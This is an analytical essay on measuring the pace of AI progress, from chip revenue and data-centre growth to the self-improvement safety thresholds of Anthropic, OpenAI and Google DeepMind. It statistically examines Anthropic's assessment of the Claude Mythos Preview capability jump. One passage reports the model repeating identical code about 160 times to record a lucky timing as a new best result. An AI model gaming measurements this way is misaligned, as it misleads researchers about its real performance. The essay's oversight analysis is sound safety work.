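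Even with regular reporting, people can read too much into a single quarter. In August 2025, Nvidia announced data-centre revenue of $41.1 billion, which UNB reported was 56% higher than a year before but below the $41.3 billion analysts expected. Liedtke, of the Associated Press, connected the results to worries that the AI craze was fading, but missing a forecast by half a percent is no evidence of that. Revenue growth had slowed, after a 3.2-fold increase in the year to January 2024 and a 2.4-fold increase the year after. But an American export ban in April 2025 had also hit a chip for the Chinese market that made up about 13% of Nvidia's AI computing sales.

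Revenue and computing power can also change at different rates. Performance per dollar has risen by an average of 49% a year since 2023, but Epoch AI found that it was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as Blackwell chips took over. A year of revenue figures might not show most of that change.

Data centres give earlier warning because they are visible in satellite images and building permits before they open. In June 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the capacity of the largest data centre had grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024. The estimate rests on only ten record-setting observations, and in simulations that added random errors to their capacities and dates, 90% of the growth rates fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year. Epoch AI expects no data centre to be much larger than Colossus 2, in Memphis, until the second half of 2027. If that is right, a flat record in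 early 2027 will reflect construction schedules that were already known. The series doesn't measure the size of training runs, since a company may use only part of a data centre for one run or connect several sites.

Capital spending is better for judging whether companies can afford to keep building. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their cash from operations in the third quarter. To keep increasing spending at that pace, the companies would have to borrow more or draw on savings. But these totals include buildings and equipment for other purposes, and companies spend the money well before the chips are in use.

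Estimates for individual AI developers are closer to the question of training, but less precise. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates OpenAI's capacity in two ways, in units equivalent to one Nvidia H100 chip:

| Method | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical power | 384,000 | 1.74 million | 4.5× |
| Cloud spending | 506,000 | 1.64 million | 3.2× |

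The two estimates are almost the same for the end of 2025, and their intervals overlap in both years. But the 2024 figures differ by about 30%, so one method implies much faster growth than the other. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that compute spending was growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. Developers can grow faster than the chip supply for a while by taking a larger share of it, but Epoch AI expects their growth to depend more on total production as that share rises.

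Chip sales put only a very loose limit on the largest training run. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s. Running for a year at 40% of their peak speed, those chips could perform about 5 × 10²⁹ operations, a thousand times as many as Grok 4's training took. A company could double the size of its largest run, or stop increasing it, without noticeably changing global chip sales.

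## Company safety thresholds that depend on the rate of progress

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a policy listing AI capabilities that require stronger safeguards. All three policies cover the risk of a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. The companies watch for this partly by tracking the rate of progress, so a safety decision can depend on a rate estimated from a few noisy scores.

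### The wording of the three thresholds

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* compares the three policies, and the table below summarises them.

| Company and policy | Speed-up | Duration | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.2 (April 2026) | Double the rate expected without significant AI contributions | Two years' progress in one | Plausibly a substantial cause |
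| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | A generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Several months | The model causes it |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 (September 2025) | "Substantially" faster than historical rates | None given | Developers have used the model to speed up AI development |

Anthropic's threshold refers to a doubling of the rate of AI progress itself. If computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, the effective scale of training grows ninefold. At double that rate, it would grow about 81-fold in a year. Doubling each researcher's output wouldn't be enough, because progress also depends on other inputs.

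Anthropic has changed the threshold's wording more than once in 2026. Under version 3.1, which applied in early April, a model could cross the threshold by replacing all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or by dramatically accelerating progress, for example by doubling its pace. Version 3.2 added that AI need only be a plausible cause of the doubling. Version 3.3 was in force by June, and Anthropic summarised its second route as acceleration for reasons that "likely" relate to automated research. The difference matters when the cause is unclear, because a 30% chance that AI caused a doubling is plausible but not likely.

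There is also no way to measure the baseline, which is how fast progress would have been without AI's help. If AI had already raised the pace by a quarter, double the recent pace would be two and a half times the pace without AI. Comparing new models with the recent trend would then set the threshold too high.

OpenAI gives the step from o1 to o3 as an example of a generation, and four weeks as an example of the shortened time. Epoch AI's table puts that step at 4.4 ECI points. With an error of 2 points in each score, gaining 4.4 points in four weeks would be only 1.2 standard errors above the usual gain for that period. Three such generations in twelve weeks would add 13 points instead of about 3, a difference of 3.5 standard errors. The threshold would be too easy to cross by chance if it didn't require the pace to last several months.

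### How Anthropic measured the Mythos Preview jump

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners on 7 April 2026. The accompanying *System Card* (2026), a safety and capability report, introduced the AECI, an index that tracks the company's rate of progress. The index covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Only a few shared benchmarks and models link the public and internal data. Most of the index's benchmarks are also too easy for Mythos Preview, which makes its score uncertain.

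To calculate a slope ratio, Anthropic takes the best-scoring configuration of each of its models and drops any model that didn't beat all its predecessors. It then chooses a breakpoint, fits a two-piece line and divides the later slope by the earlier one. Anthropic tried a breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3.

The slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the breakpoint at Opus 4.6. Both fits include the same jump, but the second spreads it over only the 61 days between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. The range of ratios therefore reflects the choice of breakpoint. It isn't a confidence interval, and errors in the scores would widen the range.

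Anthropic also refitted the index without certain families of benchmarks and groups of models. It then refitted the index as of each past release date, using only the data available at the time, to check whether every new model had looked like a break when it came out. The size of the bend varied significantly between these versions, and Anthropic considered the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty.

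*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* takes scores of about 152 for Opus 4.6 and 161 for Mythos Preview from Anthropic's chart. That is a gain of 9 points, while the old trend would give just under 3. If each score has an error of 2 points and lasting shocks are 5 points per root-year (σ = 5, as earlier), the excess over the trend is about 1.8 standard errors. That is unusual, but less so for a model that people singled out because it was above the trend.

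### Anthropic's reasons for not crediting AI

Anthropic accepted that its trend had bent upwards but gave four reasons for concluding that AI hadn't doubled the pace of research. Outsiders can examine two of them, at least in part.

One argument is that the slope measures past progress, while the threshold concerns future progress. Earlier models helped to build Mythos Preview, so even if AI caused the jump, Mythos Preview didn't cause it. This is right about the timing, but *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that the inference is backward. If weaker models had already caused a large acceleration, we should expect a stronger model to cause an even larger one. I agree, especially since version 3.2 of the policy covers a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it observes.

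Anthropic asked technical staff how much more productive they were with Mythos Preview than with no AI, and the average answer was about fourfold. The company estimated that this would less than double overall progress, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas at scale. Doubling progress would take a productivity gain of about fortyfold, roughly ten times what staff reported.

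Redwood Research checks this with a simple model:

speed of progress = ⅔ × L^0.55 + ⅓

L is how many times faster employees work, with the supply of computing power for experiments unchanged. The exponent reflects how much research depends on labour, and the fixed third is progress from larger training runs. A fourfold speed-up of labour makes progress 1.75 times as fast, and doubling the rate of progress takes a 5.3-fold speed-up. Redwood Research understands that the AI Futures Project's model would require about an eightfold speed-up for the same doubling. At Anthropic's fortyfold figure, the formula makes progress more than five times as fast.

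The result is sensitive to the exponent. Redwood Research considers exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, and for a fourfold speed-up these give results of 1.3 and 2.1. If the other numbers are right, Anthropic's estimate implies an exponent of about 0.25, just below that range. Anthropic could settle much of this disagreement by publishing its model.

The survey is probably a bigger problem than the formula. It was an informal, opt-in poll with 130 responses, and a fourfold gain on the tasks people now do doesn't mean that everyone at the company works four times as fast. Redwood Research guesses that AI actually makes labour about 1.55 times as fast, which would make progress only about 1.2 times as fast. It disputes Anthropic's conversion, but it also doubts that AI had come close to doubling the rate of progress.

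Outsiders can't check the other two reasons. Anthropic interviewed the people behind the gains it could identify and concluded that AI had not significantly helped them. The company calls this its most direct evidence but also the hardest to substantiate publicly, because the details are sensitive. It gave external reviewers more information. Anthropic also followed up early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own, and found that each contribution was real but either smaller than it had seemed or different in kind. Anthropic notes that this check has a selection bias, because it looked into positive claims and would have missed contributions that nobody had noticed.

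Anthropic based its decision mainly on its experience of using Mythos Preview, which didn't seem close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. In one example it gives, the model counted noise as an improvement. After finishing an optimisation task, it ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeating identical code to get a lucky measurement, and recorded a new best time that was about two standard deviations better than its usual result. In a survey of 18 staff, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three more months of work on the surrounding tools.

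In an external test on an unpublished machine-learning problem, Mythos Preview rediscovered four of five key insights, while Opus 4.6 rediscovered two. If the two models were equally capable and each insight were an independent trial, Mythos Preview would still do at least that well about a quarter of the time.

Anthropic uses the lack of overall acceleration to rule out the feedback loop, on the grounds that if progress hasn't sped up, AI can't be speeding it up much. This is reasonable only while other inputs grow as before. Redwood Research's formula attributes a fixed third of progress to growth in training runs. If that growth stopped and AI made the remaining research 1.5 times as productive, total progress would continue at its old rate. The slope ratio would stay flat even though AI was contributing substantially.

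### Three readings of the later scores

Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Mythos Preview and scored only about 1 point above the old trend line, while Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above it. Opus 4.8 was on the line. Neither Opus model advanced Anthropic's frontier, so the slope ratios stayed the same. Their scores show that the jump hadn't spread to the Opus series, although Opus 4.7 came out too soon for Mythos Preview to have contributed much to its development.

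Claude Mythos 5 followed on 9 June and scored 161.3. Anthropic judged that this score was as far above the old trend line as Mythos Preview's had been. It concluded that the old trend was continuing, "simply shifted up by the Mythos Preview capability jump", and that compounding acceleration would have widened the gap.

The table compares this level shift with two alternatives, that Mythos Preview's score was a fluke and that the slope doubled afterwards. The predictions use an old slope of 13.6 points a year and Mythos Preview's score of 158.9 in the June version of the index, and assume that this score was still 5.8 points above the line.

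| Model | Score | Fluke | Jump, then old slope | Jump, then doubled slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, June | 161.3 | 155.5 | 161.3 | 163.6 |
| Opus 5, July | 162.1 | 157.1 | 162.9 | 167.0 |
| Fable 5.2, November | 179.4 | 161.2 | 167.0 | 175.0 |

Mythos 5's score matches Anthropic's reading almost exactly, but the match is weak evidence for it. After two months, the predictions for the old slope and the doubled slope differ by only 2.3 points, while the published intervals imply a standard error of about 2.7 points for the gain from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5. The 95% interval for the yearly pace runs from −16 to 44 points. The models share many benchmarks, so their errors may be correlated, but even with a correlation of 0.5 the interval would include a doubling. Mythos Preview's score of 158.9 was also the highest among several snapshots. If luck raised it, the measured gain to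 Mythos 5 is smaller than the true gain.

The fluke explanation fits the data less well, because Mythos 5 is 5.8 points above what that explanation predicts. Shared benchmarks also weaken this evidence, because tests that happened to suit Mythos Preview would probably suit its successor too.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gave the model a score of 162.1, with an interval from 158.0 to 167.3. It was the first Opus model above the trend. Anthropic called the picture "not conclusive" and didn't interpret the result as a further change in slope. The score fits a jump followed by the old slope better than it fits a doubled slope, which would have put Opus 5 about 1.7 standard errors higher.

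Within the Opus series, however, the pace looked faster. If the old line did not shift, the models went from 1 point above it in April to 5 points above in July, about twice the old rate of progress. The standard error of that ratio is about 0.8, so the apparent speedup could easily be chance. Anthropic could also have applied a method first used for Mythos Preview to its Opus models, in which case the faster gains would be a delayed copy of the same jump.

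Anthropic left Opus 5 out of the slope calculation because its score was statistically indistinguishable from Mythos 5's. The original rule counts any model that beats every earlier score, even by 0.8 points, as Opus 5 did. Leaving it out didn't hide an acceleration, because the rise from 161.3 to 162.1 in 45 days is a pace of under 7 points a year, and including it would probably have lowered the recent slope.

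By November, the scores no longer fit a jump followed by a return to the old slope. Fable 5.2's score of 179.4 is 12 points higher than that pattern predicts and 4 points higher than the doubled slope predicts. The score comes from a later version of the index, but refits have so far moved scores by much less than 12 points. Mythos Preview went from about 161 to 158.9 between April and June, and the public index rose by about 3 points in the autumn.

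From Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2, Anthropic's frontier rose about 2.5 times as fast as its old trend. Assuming the same errors and shocks as before, the 95% interval for this ratio is roughly 1.4 to 3.7. If 3 of the points came from refitting, the ratio falls to 2.2. A second jump in the autumn would explain the scores about as well as a steeper line, but if jumps continue every seven months, the average pace has still increased.

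### What METR's reviews could establish

METR reviewed Mythos 5 before its release and found the results consistent with a roughly on-trend advance. METR thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model misread some nuanced instructions and chose poor measures of success on an open-ended task. But METR's tests didn't establish an upper limit on the model's ability, so they couldn't rule out a large jump. METR also relied on a little additional information from Anthropic and said a more confident assessment would need more time, tests and information.

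Anthropic said in June that AI's contribution was "well short of" a sustained doubling of progress, and in July that it was "short of" one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, described the new model's ability to accelerate research as in line with current trends and reported that METR's findings agreed. Being in line with current trends is less reassuring than being in line with the old trend, because if the pace rises gradually, each model can be close to the latest trend while the trend itself gets steeper.

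Mowshowitz concluded from METR's October assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic that progress was about twice as fast as before. If so, the rate condition in Anthropic's threshold was roughly met, and the decision depended on whether automated research had plausibly caused the doubling. The evidence on that question is the hardest to check because of Anthropic's redactions.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* suggests checking whether training or experimental compute has departed from its trend, which could explain faster progress without AI's help, and whether progress on AI research benchmarks has sped up too. The compute explanation would be fairly easy to test if Anthropic published the compute used for each model.

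### Five times the trend for three months

The same paper proposes a minimum threshold for all three companies. A model would cross it by causing AI progress at least five times as fast as the trend for at least three months. To measure this, the test takes a company's latest frontier model and an earlier one, at least three months apart, and divides the difference in their scores by the time between them. It then divides that rate by a baseline slope. The baseline comes from a fixed period because, if it were updated as progress sped up, the test might never detect a break from the trend.

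OpenAI's threshold is progress at five times the normal rate for "several months", interpreted here as three. That would add an extra year of normal progress, as would Anthropic's threshold of twice the normal rate for a year. The two thresholds are equal in this sense only if progress in 2024 ran at the average rate for 2018 to 2024, and the evidence for faster progress from 2024 makes that doubtful.

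Tests can also require the same amount of extra progress without being interchangeable. A company whose rate of progress doubled and stayed doubled would gain an extra year of progress every year without ever reaching five times the trend. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* presents its proposal as a minimum standard that every company has implicitly accepted. The proposal works as a minimum standard, but it can't replace a threshold meant to detect a doubling.

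For Mythos Preview, the test skips Opus 4.6, which was only 61 days older, and starts from Opus 4.5:

(161 − 145) / 134 days = 43.6 points a year

The baseline slope, from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, is 16.4 points a year, so the ratio is 2.66. The AECI intervals published in June suggest a standard error of about 2 points per score. If the errors are independent, the standard error is 2.8 points for the 16-point gain and about 0.5 for the ratio. The ratio is then five standard errors below 5, but only 1.4 standard errors above 2.

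This calculation treats the baseline as exact, although it also comes from two scores. If those scores have the same error, the 95% interval widens from about 1.7–3.6 to 1.6–4.5, which still excludes 5 and includes 2. Misreading one score on the chart by a point changes the ratio by another 0.17. Starting from Opus 4.6 instead gives a ratio of 3.29, but the standard error doubles to about 1.0 and the interval reaches 5.3. This added uncertainty is a good argument for the three-month minimum.

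Opus 4.5's low starting score raised the ratio considerably. Extending the baseline from Claude 3 Opus puts Opus 4.5 at about 150, but it scored 145. Mythos Preview gained 10 points more than the trend would give, about half of them because Opus 4.5 started below the line. Measuring from the line instead of from Opus 4.5's score gives a ratio of 1.8, close to Anthropic's lowest slope ratio.

The ratio for Fable 5.2, starting from Opus 5, is about 3.6, or 2.9 if refitting added 3 points, both below the threshold of 5. The unreleased model that scored 186.3 would bring the ratio to about 4 if we count it from early December. The paper's preferred date for a model is when it becomes available inside the company, but outsiders usually know only the release date. A company could also stay below the threshold by waiting, because a gain of 20.5 points is five times the baseline over three months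 but only three times over five months.

### False alarms and late detection

Anthropic objects to thresholds based only on the overall pace of progress, because hiring, better tools or more computing power could trigger them even if AI isn't speeding up its own development. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* replies that faster progress may justify extra precautions whatever its cause, since it leaves less time to prepare for misuse and other dangers. Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different precautions. Defences against misuse need to keep up with any acceleration, while the need for measures aimed at self-improving AI depends on what is causing it.

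The table shows how often a single comparison of two models would cross each of three possible thresholds, assuming the 16.4-point baseline, errors of 2 points per score and lasting shocks of 5 points per root-year.

| Threshold | Pace unchanged | Pace doubled | Pace five times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the trend over three months | 14% | 50% | 99.9% |
| Twice the trend over one year | 0.2% | 50% | nearly 100% |
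| Five times the trend over three months | under 0.001% | 0.06% | 50% |

The five-times threshold almost never gives a false alarm, but it also almost never detects a doubling. A one-year test for a doubling also gives few false alarms, but it takes a year. When the true pace is exactly at a threshold, the outcome depends on chance.

How many false alarms are acceptable depends on how much harm they do. If needless precautions do harm C and missing a real acceleration does harm L, precautions are worthwhile when the probability of a real acceleration exceeds C/(C + L), which is 9% when L is ten times C. In the earlier example with a 38% false positive rate, 21% of alarms were real, which would be enough to justify precautions. A company can keep C low by investigating more closely after a weak signal and imposing burdensome restrictions only after a strong one.

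Late detection matters more if acceleration compounds. Suppose a company releases a model every four months, and each one raises the pace of research by a quarter. The pace reaches about twice the original rate during the third period, months 8 to 12. At month 12, the average over the previous year is only 1.6 times the original rate. That average doesn't reach 2 until just after month 16, when the current pace is about three times the original. The five-times threshold first triggers at month 32. By then, the company has made more progress than it would have made in eight years at the original rate.

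Part of this delay would remain even if every score were exact. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview on 24 February, six weeks before its release, but its effect on research could appear only in the scores of later models. Mythos 5 came out 15 weeks after staff began using Mythos Preview, and Opus 5 after 21 weeks, and work on both may have begun before Mythos Preview was available. A slope measured at a model's release reflects research done with older models, so the company needs to assess the newest model's effect on research before any successor has a score. Surveys, records of internal use and controlled experiments can provide earlier evidence, but their results can be hard to interpret, as the fourfold productivity figure shows.
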